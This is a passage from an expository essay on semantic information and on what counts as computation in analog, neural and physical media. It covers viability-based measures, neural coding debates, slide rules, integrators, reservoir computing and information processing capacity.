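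| What the bird's memory still distinguishes | Mutual information (bits) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tree and the weather | 2 | 0.9 |
| The tree only | 1 | 0.9 |
| The weather only | 1 | 0.6 |
| "Oak on a wet day" from everything else | 0.811 | 0.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 |

The full scramble lowers survival from 0.9 to 0.6, so the value of the information is 0.3. The smallest amount of mutual information that keeps survival at 0.9 is 1 bit, the bit about the tree. The bird therefore has 1 bit of semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 0.5.

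The same calculation gives each memory state a content, which is the set of probabilities of the environment's states under the best partial scramble. When the bird's memory is in the state for "oak, wet", its content is that the food is certainly in the oak and that the day is equally likely to be wet or dry. The content leaves out the weather because the weather made no difference. The content is not always unique. If the bird remembered two stores of food, and either would be enough for the winter, scrambling its memory of just one store would do no harm, and the content would depend on which one was scrambled.

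Kolchinsky and Wolpert ran a similar calculation for a simulated agent. The agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations and can eat any food within one step of it. It has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information, which identify the location that contains food. But it can reach food in any of the three middle locations immediately, so it doesn't need to tell these apart. Only 1.37 bits are therefore semantic, an efficiency of about 0.6.

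These examples concern information that a system has at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also measure information that it picks up along the way, for which they use transfer entropy:

T(Y → X) = I(Y_t ; X_{t+1} | X_t)

Transfer entropy measures how much the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state, once the system's present state is known. It makes Swampman an easy case. If lightning produced many swampmen in random surroundings, their memories would not correlate with those surroundings, so at first there would be no correlations to scramble. But once they began using their eyes to avoid deep water, they would be using information to survive, even though they had no history of selection or learning.

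### The forager simulation

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to a system with many more variables. A simulated forager moves across a square field at constant speed, burning fuel. Food appears at random places and decays. When food comes within the sensing range R, the forager turns and moves towards it until the food is within its reach r. The forager dies when it runs out of fuel, and its viability is its expected lifetime.

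The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the forager sets off in a random direction within an angle of πη on either side of the correct one. With η = 0 it heads straight for the food, and with η = 1 it may go in any direction. The transfer entropy each time it detects food is log₂ (1/η), so every halving of the noise adds one bit. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, and the forager always started with half a tank of fuel.

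A little noise hardly shortened the foragers' lives. Beyond a critical level, their expected lifetime fell steeply. The critical level follows from geometry. A forager that sets off at an angle θ from food at distance R will pass within R sin θ of it, so it can still collect the food if sin θ is no greater than r/R. It therefore begins to miss when

η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

For example, if the forager's reach is a tenth of its sensing range, it can be up to 5.7 degrees off course and still reach the food. This corresponds to a noise level of 0.032, or about 5 bits. An extra bit lengthens the forager's life most when the sensor is close to this threshold. With a much worse sensor, the forager would still miss most of its targets after gaining a bit, and with a much better one, it would reach the food without the extra bit.

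Sowinski and colleagues tried six speeds and four styles of movement, which changed how long the foragers lived but not where the threshold fell. Even a forager with a useless sensor runs into some food by chance. Their formula implies that such a forager would become practically immortal at a certain speed, and that at half that speed it lives on average twice as long as its initial fuel would last.

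The plateau is not perfectly flat, which causes a difficulty for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. They require a partial scramble to leave viability exactly unchanged, but any noise makes the forager travel slightly further and so slightly shortens its expected life. A perfect sensor also carries infinitely many bits about direction, because an exact angle takes infinitely many digits to specify. By the strict definition, all of this information is semantic. To get the figure of 5 bits, one has to ignore small losses of viability.

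In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) mention similar thresholds in other models, including a model of a planet whose living things regulate its climate. They suggest using synthetic cells to test the theory in the laboratory.

### The choice of timescale and of viability

The bird's memory of its food is worth 0.3 over a winter, but nothing over an hour, which the bird would survive anyway, or over a century, by the end of which it would be dead regardless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a timescale on which information can affect survival, which for people is between a tenth of a second and a hundred years. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that the result depends strictly on the chosen instant. It also measures viability as the probability that the system is in one of a specified set of states,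 and uses channel capacity instead of mutual information. A figure in semantic bits means little without these details, and two such figures may not be comparable.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that scientists could make the choices more objective by finding the division into system and environment, the timescale and the starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. This might also help to find agents in an unfamiliar physical system. But this method would not determine the viability function, which is the most contentious choice. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories that begin with a goal such as profit, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal and not for the system. They admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function in their own framework. They defend this by arguing that one can define viability for anything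 from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system must usually exist to achieve any other goal.

Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe viability as a property that emerges from the dynamics of the system and its environment. The dynamics determine how long a bird will live, but not whether survival is the right thing to measure. Shea mentions male spiders that mate even though the female will then eat them. If viability is the male's own survival, his information about where to find a female has negative value. A historical test gives the opposite result, because this information helped his ancestors to reproduce.

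### Whether survival is the right standard for thought

In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, Rovelli calls information directly meaningful if erasing it would change the chance of survival. Most of what people think about has no obvious effect on survival, and Rovelli gives the example of reading today's newspaper. He also counts information as meaningful if it makes directly meaningful information easier to acquire. A bacterium surrounded by food does not need to know where the food is, but its ability to sense food could save it in a famine. This second criterion includes newspapers, but it makes the standard much looser, because almost any fact might one day lead to a useful one.

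McGregor replaces survival with success at a task. In one example, Alice swallows a capsule containing a slip of paper with a number N written on it, then hears N and has to say what 317 × N is. Her stomach now carries as much information about N as her brain does. If her brain state were scrambled so that it corresponded to a random number, she would almost always answer wrong. Scrambling the slip by writing a random number on it would not affect her answers, so the slip carries no semantic information for this task.

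The result depends on the choice of task, just as it did on the choice of viability function. If Alice's task were to supply N to a surgeon, the slip would be useful. This dependence seems acceptable when an experimenter has set the task, but it leaves open what Alice's thoughts are about when nobody has set her one.

McGregor also finds a limit to the method that applies whatever task is chosen. When Alice has heard "245" but has not yet done the multiplication, her brain already carries all the information needed to identify the answer, 77,665, because each N has exactly one product. Mutual information is therefore the same before and after the calculation. Semantic information is also the same, since scrambling either state would prevent her from answering correctly. Yet before the calculation she can say "245" but not "77,665". The calculation changes the form of the information, and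 the framework measures only its amount and content.

### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

Neuroscientists can change the activity of particular neurons and observe what an animal does, although nobody can pair brains and environments at random. Salzman, Britten and Newsome did this in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990). They trained rhesus monkeys to report the direction of motion in a display of moving dots. Only some of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random, so the researchers could make the task harder by reducing the proportion that moved together.

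The researchers then passed a weak current through small clusters of neurons in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex. Neurons there fire most for motion in a particular direction, and this direction tends to be similar for neighbouring neurons. The current biased the monkeys' reports towards the direction for which the stimulated neurons fire most. If the rest of the brain did not use this activity, the current should have made no difference to the reports, or at most made them less accurate.

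Because the dots on the screen did not change, the bias in the monkeys' reports is evidence of what Pohl and colleagues call functionality, and not just of correlation. The current also biased the reports toward upward motion when it stimulated "upward" neurons and toward downward motion when it stimulated "downward" ones, which it would not have done if it had merely disturbed the monkeys.

Stimulation tests something different from scrambling. It shows that activity in these neurons can influence a report, but not how much the monkeys normally depend on that activity, since other areas might carry enough information to do the task. A current also makes many neurons fire together in an unnatural way. The experiment leaves open what the neurons represent, because later stages would respond the same way whether they represented motion in the world, motion across the retina, or the report that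 would earn a reward.

### Codes that only an experimenter can read

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, questioned the practice of describing neural activity as a code, and replied to commentators in *Neural coding* (2019). In a typical experiment, a scientist presents a known stimulus, such as a striped pattern at a particular angle, records the spikes, and finds that one can work out the stimulus from them. The scientist can observe both the stimulus and the spikes, but the animal has only its own neural activity, with no independent record of the stimulus to compare it with. Decoding a signal literally means turning it back into the original message, and Brette sees no reason to think that a brain turns its spikes back into the angle of the pattern.

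Brette adds that a code needs a reader who already knows what the symbols stand for. If the reader is another part of the brain, we have to explain how that part understands the code, and so on without end.

Several commentators accepted part of Brette's criticism. De Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers too often study what they themselves can decode, and proposed studying what the brain could decode instead. Brette answers that this keeps the metaphor, since the brain still does not literally decode anything. But a weaker claim, that the part of a system that uses a signal only has to react to it, avoids the regress. The pump, for example, only has to start when the needle drops. Shea likewise says that Millikan's consumers need only react to a representation, without interpreting it. On this reading, de Wit and colleagues are asking which differences in neural activity affect what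 happens later, and experiments can test this.

Gallistel defended codes more strongly, arguing that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract the sun's compass direction from its intended direction of travel to find its heading relative to the sun, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette objects that this turns a scientist's way of solving the problem into a claim about the animal. McGregor gives the example of catching a baseball. A physicist could predict where the ball will land by calculating its path, but a fielder can catch it by running so that its image moves at a constant rate across the visual field, without encoding its speed or landing point. The example does not prove Gallistel wrong about the sun, but it shows that success at a task is not enough to establish which quantities a brain encodes.

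Schultz and Gava offered a more modest definition, on which neural codes are the rules that relate events in the world to neural activity. Brette replies that the firing of heart cells also varies with running speed, and that Schultz and Gava themselves would not call this a code. Use does not explain the difference, because the body uses this correlation too. An animal whose heart sped up and slowed down at random would run badly. So a correlation can be useful without being a representation, unless we say that the heart represents running speed.

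Brette accepts talk of codes in some cases. Receptors in the eye turn light into electrical signals, and the optic nerve has to carry a lot of information through a narrow channel, so it makes sense to ask how efficiently they do this. Brette objects to extending the idea to perception and thought as a whole. Evidence from stimulation would probably not change Brette's mind, because Brette also regards "the firing of neuron X causes behaviour B" as a poor explanation for a system whose parts all influence one another.

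Rathkopf keeps the measurements while granting that correlation is not enough. The amount of information in a signal depends on what its receiver can distinguish. A picture file might contain two megabits for the modem that downloads it, but only one bit for a terrorist looking for a hidden instruction to attack or wait. So when neuroscientists report that a frog's auditory neuron transmits 133 bits a second, Rathkopf takes them to be describing how well the neuron does its job within a larger system that responds to the world. That rate is about 90% of the maximum that the variation in the neuron's spikes would allow. It would be surprising if evolution had produced such a finely tuned signal and nothing used it.

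That inference is reasonable, but it assumes something about what evolution has optimised. Rathkopf notes that evolution might have favoured the most information per unit of energy, in which case a search for the most informative stimulus could pick the wrong one. A high rate is therefore a good reason to look for something that uses the signal, and changing the signal in an experiment can then show whether anything does.

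## Defining computation in analog, neural and other non-digital media

When the tank gauge's needle drops and the pump starts, the system uses information about the water level. Whether it also computes depends on what counts as computation. The most exact definition comes from the mathematical theory that Alan Turing and other logicians developed in the 1930s. It covers what Piccinini and Scarantino call digital computation, the processing of strings of digits according to general rules. A digit here is any state of a component that the system can reliably distinguish from the component's other states, as a chip distinguishes 5 volts from 0 volts. It need not stand for a number.

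### Why a definition in terms of digits seems too narrow

Maley compares two ways of storing the number 86 in a circuit. A digital computer stores it as 01010110, using eight voltages that are each 5 volts for a 1 or 0 volts for a 0. An analog computer can store it as a single voltage of 86 volts. If noise raises every voltage by a tenth of a volt, the digital computer still stores exactly 86, because 5.1 volts counts as a 1 and 0.1 volts counts as a 0, but the analog computer now stores 86.1. An analog machine always has a margin of error within which it cannot distinguish two values, so Piccinini and Scarantino conclude that its voltages are not digits.

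Brains are harder to classify. A neuron either fires or does not, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts inferred from this that neural processes are digital computations. But the evidence suggests that a neuron's firing rate matters most, and firing rates do not fall into a fixed set of distinct types. Piccinini and Scarantino leave open whether neural computation is digital, analog or something else. Waves on water have no separate components whose states could form a string. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023) point out in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics offers* that a wave front extends over an area and moves, so an observer has to identify and track it before measuring anything.

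Yet it would be strange to deny that analog devices compute. Turing abstracted his theory from the work of human computers, people employed to do calculations. Maley notes that they used slide rules, which are analog, as well as pencil and paper, and that Turing set out to describe only their work with digits.

Defining computation as "information processing" seemed to cover all these media. Mutual information applies to continuous quantities as well as to digits, and a voltage, a spike train or a wave can correlate with a stimulus just as a string can. In the 1940s and 1950s the cyberneticians, who studied control in machines and animals, combined Shannon's theory of information with Turing's theory of computation. According to Piccinini and Scarantino, they at first used information to describe what a system transmitted and computation to describe how it controlled its behavior. Psychologists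 and neuroscientists who adopted these ideas later stopped distinguishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* warns that the resulting view is less clear than it may seem, because "information" has several meanings.

### A definition that depends on interpretation

In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?* (1990), Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski defined a computer broadly, without mentioning digits, as a physical system whose states "can be taken as representing" the states of some other system. We can then explain its changes of state by referring to abstract properties, such as numbers and the relations between them, and not only to physical causes. An explanation of how a molecule travels down a nerve fibre refers only to physical interactions, so it does not describe a computation. An explanation of how neurons derive an object's distance from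 the slight difference between the two eyes' images describes a computation because it refers to quantities and a function relating them.

They also define this more exactly, saying that a system computes a function f when one mapping takes its physical inputs to x, another takes its physical outputs to y, and f(x) = y. An adding machine, for instance, has to go from a state that stands for 2 and 3 to a state that stands for 5.

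On this definition, whether something is a computer depends partly on somebody's interests. Churchland and colleagues compare computers to weeds. No experiment could show that a plant is a weed, because that depends on whether a gardener wants it. They accept that a sieve could count as a computer, since it sorts its inputs by a rule, but they doubt that anyone has a reason to care about the rule. A rock whose shadow can be used to tell the time is a simple computer because people care what time it is. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a valley computes the lowest point of a surface, perhaps faster than a digital computer could. Nobody could adapt the marble to a problem with three or more dimensions, but Churchland and colleagues regard ease of programming as a practical advantage, not a requirement for being a computer.

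They also say that neuroscientists have to discover what the brain computes, since nobody designed it and our intuitions may be misleading. This fits awkwardly with the comparison to weeds, because if our interest is what makes something a computer, we can hardly discover that the brain is one. The best way to reconcile the two claims is to say that interest leads us to ask which function a piece of tissue computes, while experiments show which functions its activity follows. But the activity of any physical system follows some function, and the philosopher Rick Grush later objected that the definition cannot distinguish computation from any other complex causal process. Other accounts add further requirements. Piccinini's mechanistic account requires that the system have the function of computing, and *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) requires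 that someone use the system to predict the outcome of an abstract process.

### Multiplying with two pieces of wood

A slide rule shows how much of a computation can depend on interpretation. On a rule with a scale 25 centimetres long, the mark for a number n is 25 log₁₀ n centimetres from the left-hand end. To multiply 2 by 3, an engineer moves the sliding piece until its left-hand end is at the 2 on the fixed piece, then finds the 3 on the slide and reads off the number opposite it. The wood adds two lengths:

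25 log₁₀ 2 + 25 log₁₀ 3 = 7.526 + 11.928 = 19.454 cm

The mark at 19.454 centimetres is labelled 6. The slide's position correlates with the first number the engineer chose. The place where the engineer looks correlates with both numbers, and therefore with their product. Neither position needs to correlate with anything the numbers represent.

If the manufacturer had printed ordinary centimetres on the same two pieces, the same movement would have added 7.526 to 11.928. The only physical difference would be the ink. The lengths correlate in the same way under both sets of marks, so the correlation doesn't determine whether the slide rule multiplies or adds. Churchland and colleagues similarly say that two pieces of wood become a slide rule only with the proper representations.

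The slide rule also has a margin of error, as analog devices do. If the engineer misplaces the slide by a tenth of a millimetre, the answer is off by a factor of 10^(0.01/25), or about 0.09%, and 6 becomes roughly 6.006. No one could read that difference reliably, so the rule has no definite list of possible answers.

### Turning velocity into position

An electronic integrator differs from a slide rule in that it works continuously and without anyone moving it. Suppose a sensor on a trolley produces 1 volt for every metre per second of the trolley's speed. This voltage drives a current through a resistor, and doubling the voltage doubles the current. An amplifier holds the far end of the resistor at zero volts, which forces the whole current into a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The longer the current flows, the more charge the capacitor holds, and its voltage rises in proportion.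 The output is

V_out(t) = V_out(0) − (1/RC) ∫ V_in dt

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. The minus sign is a side effect of this circuit, and a second amplifier can reverse it. With a resistance of one million ohms and a capacitance of one millionth of a farad, RC is 1 second. If the trolley travels at 2 metres per second for 3 seconds and then at 1 metre per second for 2 seconds, the output after the reversal is 6 + 2 = 8 volts, and the trolley is 8 metres from where it started.

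The input voltage correlates with the trolley's present speed, and the output voltage with its position. The correlation with position is fragile because the circuit tracks position only by adding up past speeds. If the circuit is switched on when the trolley is already 5 metres along, every later reading will be 5 metres too low unless the starting output voltage is set to 5 volts. A constant error of one thousandth of a volt in the input produces a position error of 3.6 metres after an hour.

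By the data-processing inequality, the output cannot carry more information about the trolley's position than the starting voltage and the full history of the input carry together. The integrator is useful because it combines information spread over five seconds of input into a single voltage. If a signal generator supplied the same input and there were no trolley, the circuit would go through the same voltage changes. It would still integrate its input, although its output would carry no information about any trolley's position.

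Piccinini and Scarantino define an analog computer roughly as a device whose function is to process continuous variables to solve certain differential equations. The integrator is a basic part of such machines. A slide rule cannot integrate, so it is not an analog computer in this narrow sense, though Maley counts it as one.

A tank with vertical sides also integrates, because its level rises by the total inflow divided by the area of its base. Under Churchland and colleagues' definition, the tank computes a trolley's position once someone has a reason to let the rate of inflow stand for speed and the level for distance. Anyone who thinks that a tank does not compute will want a stricter definition.

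### Separating computation from information processing

Piccinini and Scarantino use "generic computation" for a category that includes digital, analog and neural computation. A generic computation is a process whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever the process works on, such as a voltage or a spike train. It is medium-independent if the process depends only on differences between its values, not on what it is made of. An integrator's rule, for example, could apply equally well to charge or water.

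Whether computing is the same as processing information depends on which kind of computation and which kind of information one means. Digital computation doesn't require non-natural information, since a computer can alphabetize meaningless words. It also doesn't require natural information about the computer's surroundings, since a computer can multiply numbers that a user typed in for no reason. But the computer in a car does use such information, and it regulates the fuel supply successfully because its digits correlate with the state of the engine.

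Digital computation also doesn't require Shannon information, since a machine that calculates the digits of π generates none. Here Piccinini and Scarantino follow Shannon in treating probabilities as objective. People use computers because they don't know the answer in advance, so if the probabilities described the user's uncertainty, even a deterministic calculation could generate information. This counterexample therefore depends on what the probabilities measure, unlike the example of meaningless strings.

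A system can also process information without digital computation. A digital-to-analog converter might turn the string 101, which is 5 in binary, into a signal of 5 volts. If all eight three-digit binary strings are equally likely and each gets its own voltage, the output carries 3 bits of information about the input. Piccinini and Scarantino do not count this as digital computation, because the output is a voltage rather than a string of digits. The integrator is another example, because both its input and output are continuous.

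They hold, however, that all information processing is generic computation. They argue that whether a vehicle carries Shannon information depends on probabilities and not on the material, so information is medium-independent, and generic computation is broad enough to include any processing of it. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because the amount of information may be independent of the medium even if the process that acts on the carrier is not. The acidity of a stomach carries information about the last meal, and the stomach also acts on what it contains, but digestion depends on the particular chemicals, so an electrical copy with the same probabilities would not digest food.

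Piccinini and Scarantino admit that the claim that cognition involves generic computation is trivial, since they defined the term to include whatever brains do with spikes. Showing that cognition is digital computation would be a substantial discovery, and they regard that question as unsettled. They also reject a common argument that cognition involves no computation because it involves no representations. Machines can compute over meaningless strings, so the conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true.

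### Reservoir computing

The integrator and the slide rule follow simple rules that an engineer chose. In reservoir computing, the engineer instead takes a complicated medium more or less as it is, feeds signals into it, and trains only a simple device that reads the result. The medium, or reservoir, might be a network of simulated neurons with random connections, an optical circuit or a chemical reaction. The method grew out of Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks and Wolfgang Maass's liquid state machines, two kinds of neural network developed separately.

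At each moment t, the engineer measures N states of the medium, x₁(t) to x_N(t), and the readout forms a weighted sum:

answer(t) = w₀ + w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w_N x_N(t)

Training means choosing the weights that bring the answers closest to the desired ones over a set of examples. This is ordinary linear regression, which is quick and has a single best solution. The weighted sum has no memory and cannot multiply one state by another, so the medium has to supply whatever memory or multiplication a task needs.

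A weighted sum of two bits, a and b, cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 only when the bits differ. If the sum gives 0 for two zeros and 1 when either bit alone is 1, it must give 2 when both are 1. But a + b − 2ab is correct in all four cases. So if some state of the medium varies with the product ab, a readout can compute exclusive-or with weights of 1, 1 and −2 on a, b and ab. Nobody has to identify that state in advance, because regression finds the weights.

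In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used water as the medium. Motors made ripples in a shallow tray, and a camera recorded the patterns. Fernando and Sojakka passed the processed images to perceptrons, which form a weighted sum of their inputs and compare it with a threshold. From these images the perceptrons solved exclusive-or, which a perceptron cannot do from the two bits alone. They also learned to tell recordings of the spoken word "zero" from those of "one". The ripples turned a sequence of sounds into a pattern in space, because waves from earlier and later moments were on the surface at the same time.

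It is less obvious where the multiplication took place. Very small ripples pass through each other and add up, which would give the perceptrons only more sums. The product probably came partly from larger waves and partly from how light, the camera and the image processing turned the surface into numbers. If so, the whole apparatus solved exclusive-or, and how much of the computation we attribute to the water depends on where we draw the boundary between medium and readout.

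### How to measure what a medium can compute

In 2012, Joni Dambre and colleagues introduced a measure, information processing capacity, to compare media as different as neurons and chemicals. The experimenter drives the system with random inputs, each independent of the others, and chooses a target z, which is some function of the present and past inputs. The target might be the input from three steps ago, or the product of the last two inputs. The experimenter then trains the best linear readout for that target. The capacity for z is

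C(z) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (variance of z)

It is 1 if the readout reproduces the target perfectly, and 0 if the readout does no better than always guessing the average.

A leaky tank is about the simplest example. Every minute half of its water drains away, then someone tosses a coin and adds a litre if it lands heads. If b(t) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the volume is

W(t) = ½W(t−1) + b(t)

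If a system has only one state variable, its capacity for a target is the square of the linear correlation between that variable and the target. A toss has a variance of 1/4. The last toss contributes 1/4 to the variance of the volume, the one before it 1/16, the one before that 1/64, and so on, for a total of 1/3. The capacity for the last toss is therefore (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75, and for the toss before it 0.19. The capacity for the exclusive-or of the last two tosses is 0, because the average volume is the same whether they match or differ.

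Yet the volume does determine the exclusive-or of the last two tosses. After the tank has been running for a long time, it holds between 0 and 2 litres. If the last two tosses matched, the volume is in the top or bottom quarter of this range, and if they differed, it is in the middle half. So the volume carries a full bit of mutual information about the exclusive-or, but no weighted sum can extract it. Unlike mutual information, capacity therefore measures whether the information is in a form that a very simple reader can use.

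Suppose the engineer now adds a detector that is on whenever the volume is in the middle half. The readout receives both the volume and the state of the detector:

| What the readout receives | Last toss | Toss before | All earlier tosses | Exclusive-or of last two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Volume and detector | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 1 | 2 |

The totals equal the number of states measured, which is the maximum possible. The total capacity is the sum of the capacities for a complete set of mutually uncorrelated targets. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) builds such a set from the Legendre polynomials, a standard family of functions that includes u and (3u² − 1)/2. Each target accounts for some share of a state's variation.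 Because the targets are uncorrelated, their shares do not overlap, so for one state they cannot add up to more than 1. Any N states can be re-expressed as at most N uncorrelated ones, so the total for N states is at most N.

A system reaches this limit if no state is a weighted sum of the others and the system has fading memory. Fading memory means that two inputs that were similar in the recent past lead to similar states now, even if they were very different long ago. The leaky tank has fading memory because any difference in volume halves every minute and is about a thousand times smaller after ten minutes. The trolley's integrator does not, because an error in its starting voltage persists indefinitely.

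### What a high capacity shows

Dambre and colleagues simulated a simple equation from population biology, a random neural network with 50 units and a pair of reacting chemicals measured at 25 points. They concluded that almost all dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to a rule, can do useful information processing. The mathematics supports this if it means that nearly every driven system with fading memory reaches its maximum total. But the leaky tank reaches its maximum too, so a high total is no reason to call one of these systems a computer and not another.

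The total capacity also depends on the observer. In the table, the capacity doubled because the engineer added a detector, though the water behaved the same way. More detectors at other heights would raise the capacity further. Someone who films a bucket with a better camera can measure more states and may find a larger capacity in the same waves.

The more of its total capacity a system uses to remember past inputs unchanged, the less it has left for products and other nonlinear functions. Two media with the same total can therefore be good at different tasks. Grigoryeva, Henriques and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal nonlinear information processing capacity in delay-based reservoir computers*, studied optical and electronic reservoirs whose performance is sensitive to how engineers set them up.

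Some systems also fall short of the limit. For example, *Dynamical phase transitions in quantum reservoir computing* (2021) found low capacity in certain states of a quantum system and attributed this to slow convergence. The system lost the effects of its starting point so slowly that its memory hardly faded over inputs of any practical length.

Noise also lowers the capacity, because part of the variation in the states no longer comes from the input. If random splashes added as much variance to the leaky tank as the coin tosses do, its total capacity for functions of the tosses would fall from 1 to 0.5. *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (2026) extends the measure to systems with internal fluctuations, and separately counts the part of the readout's capacity not explained by past inputs. On this approach, the tank still has the other half of its capacity, but that half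 is about the splashes and can't be used to learn about the tosses.

High capacity measured at a medium's output may not come from the medium itself. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) considers a memoryless linear reservoir that receives signals already processed by other equipment. The reservoir only forms weighted sums of these signals, so its states cannot contain more independent functions of the input than the signals did, and the total capacity cannot increase. An experimenter who measured only the output could attribute memory to the reservoir that came entirely from the preprocessing.

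A more general reason for caution is that capacity is a measure of correlation, despite the word "processing" in its name. For a single state, it is the squared correlation between that state and a function of the inputs, and for many states it is the multiple-regression equivalent. It shows which functions a trained readout *could* obtain from a medium, but not that anything in the medium uses them. The ripples on a tray of water are the same whether someone trains the perceptrons to recognise "zero", trains them to solve exclusive-or, or turns the camera off.

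### The search for a theory of non-digital computing

Engineers can use information processing capacity to compare media, but not to work out how to build a complicated machine from them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this requires a different theory from Turing's. They accept that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose equations we know, but the simulation can be wasteful. A digital simulation of a neural network needs hundreds of transistor switching events to update the effect of one connection, while a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on its past, can do the equivalent with a single voltage pulse. Digital machines use only one kind of physical event, switching between two stable states, and Turing's theory does not explain what other kinds are good for.

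The three researchers distinguish an algorithmic mode of computing from a cybernetic one. A pocket calculator that multiplies 6 by 5 is algorithmic. It receives an input, goes through a series of logical steps and stops with an answer. Their cybernetic example is the governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine by adjusting a valve. In a simple model, the valve setting p changes at the rate

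dp/dt = K(d − s)

where d is the desired speed, s is the actual speed and K is a constant. When the engine runs too slowly, the valve opens, and it goes on opening until the speed is right. The governor never finishes and never delivers an answer. Jaeger and colleagues think that brains spend most of their time in this mode, for instance when someone walks across a kitchen to the refrigerator.

They call their own proposal fluent computing. It describes a machine at several levels, as computer science does, but every variable at every level is an "observer", something that responds to a signal as a voltmeter responds to a voltage. Observers can combine into larger ones. A safety sensor on a fuel tank, for example, might combine a pressure sensor with a temperature sensor. The bottom level consists of measurable quantities in the material, and higher levels describe the task more abstractly.

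The proposal deliberately avoids the question of what a state is about. A thermometer reacts slightly to pressure and vibration as well as to temperature, and nobody can list everything that affects it. Jaeger and colleagues therefore identify what an observer responds to by specifying the observer. This is reasonable in engineering, where the designer knows what the machine is for. It is less helpful to a neuroscientist, who has the cells and wants to know what they respond to and why that matters.

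In *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020), Jaeger set aside the claim that the whole physical world computes, and said that unconventional computing lacked a formal theory. Apparently it still lacks one, as Jaeger describes the "painful absence" of a unifying theory for neuromorphic computing, the branch modeled on brains, in *From materials to maths* (2026), and warns that the mathematics will not be easy.

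Other researchers have studied when a physical process counts as a computation. In *Physical Computing*, Dehghani and Caterina (2023) used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. In their account, if one physical process follows another, the computation corresponding to the pair must be the combination of the two separate computations.

*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) applies this approach to memory in waves, using a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid as the test case. Each bounce makes a wave that dies away slowly, and the slope of the surface pushes the droplet sideways at its next bounce, so the droplet's path depends on where it has been. In an earlier experiment, physicists shifted the timing of the bounces by half a cycle relative to the waves. The droplet then retraced its path for a while, and its new waves cancelled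 the old ones. The system could therefore write, store, read and erase a record.

Dehghani argues that this is memory but not yet computation. A system computes only if its physical states can be sorted into groups so that a state's group determines which group comes next. This means that Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)), where F is the physical change, Π assigns each state to its group and G is the abstract rule. The groups must also be far enough apart for the rule to hold despite noise. An *autonomous* computation also requires that a state inside the system select the next operation. The droplet does not meet this requirement, because the experimenters decided when to shift the bounces and start the erasing.

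The tray of ripples fails the test too, because the perceptrons' answers did not affect what the motors did next. The tank whose needle starts a pump does have this kind of feedback. But a needle that is wrong one time in ten will sometimes start the pump when the tank is High, so it is doubtful that the tank's changes follow any rule reliably enough to pass the rest of the test.

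## The objection that almost every physical system would process information

Some definitions of computation admit a great deal. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a valley satisfies one of them, and a leaky tank reaches the maximum processing capacity for a system with one state variable. Critics of correlational accounts think the trouble starts earlier, with information. Correlations are so common that an account built on them seems to make nearly everything an information processor. Set out in steps, the argument is:

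1. Every physical state correlates with something else.
2. Whatever correlates with something carries information about it.
3. Whatever carries information about something represents it.
4. Whatever transforms representations computes.
5. So every physical system computes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a version of this argument among the sources of pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. It calls two of the argument's assumptions controversial: that every physical state carries information in the relevant sense, and that carrying information is enough for representation.

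### Whether everything correlates with something

Correlations often arise from interaction. In an example from the philosopher Rick Grush, retold in NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?*, the temperature of a coffee mug's outer surface depends on how warm the room is and how much coffee is in the mug, so it carries information about both.

A system can also correlate with its own past. Let X₀ be its state at the start and Xₜ its state at a later time t. If the system is deterministic, the starting state fixes the later one, so H(Xₜ | X₀) is zero and

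I(X₀; Xₜ) = H(Xₜ) − H(Xₜ | X₀) = H(Xₜ)

The information that the present state carries about the starting state therefore equals the uncertainty about the present state, which can be zero. If a tank with an open drain is always empty by noon, however full it was at dawn, its level at noon carries 0 bits about its level at dawn. To keep a full record of its past, a system must also be reversible. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) defines a reversible system as one that never takes two different states to the same later state. Classical mechanics is reversible for a closed system described in full detail, so the water that left the tank still bears some trace of the level at dawn.

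Showing that a state correlates with something is also much easier than showing that it correlates with everything. In the chain of 90% gauges, where each gauge reads the one before it, the fiftieth gauge carries about 0.00000000015 bits about the tank. An engineer would need some 20 billion pairs of readings to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing this correlation from zero. That gauge is at least connected to the tank by an unbroken chain of influence, which many pairs of systems lack.

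The argument needs only one correlate for each state, and it is hard to deny that most states have one. Dretske's standard for information excludes most of these correlations, while Scarantino's admits even the fiftieth gauge's correlation with the tank's level. But a standard that weak makes the step from information to representation less plausible, because hardly anyone would say that the fiftieth gauge represents the level.

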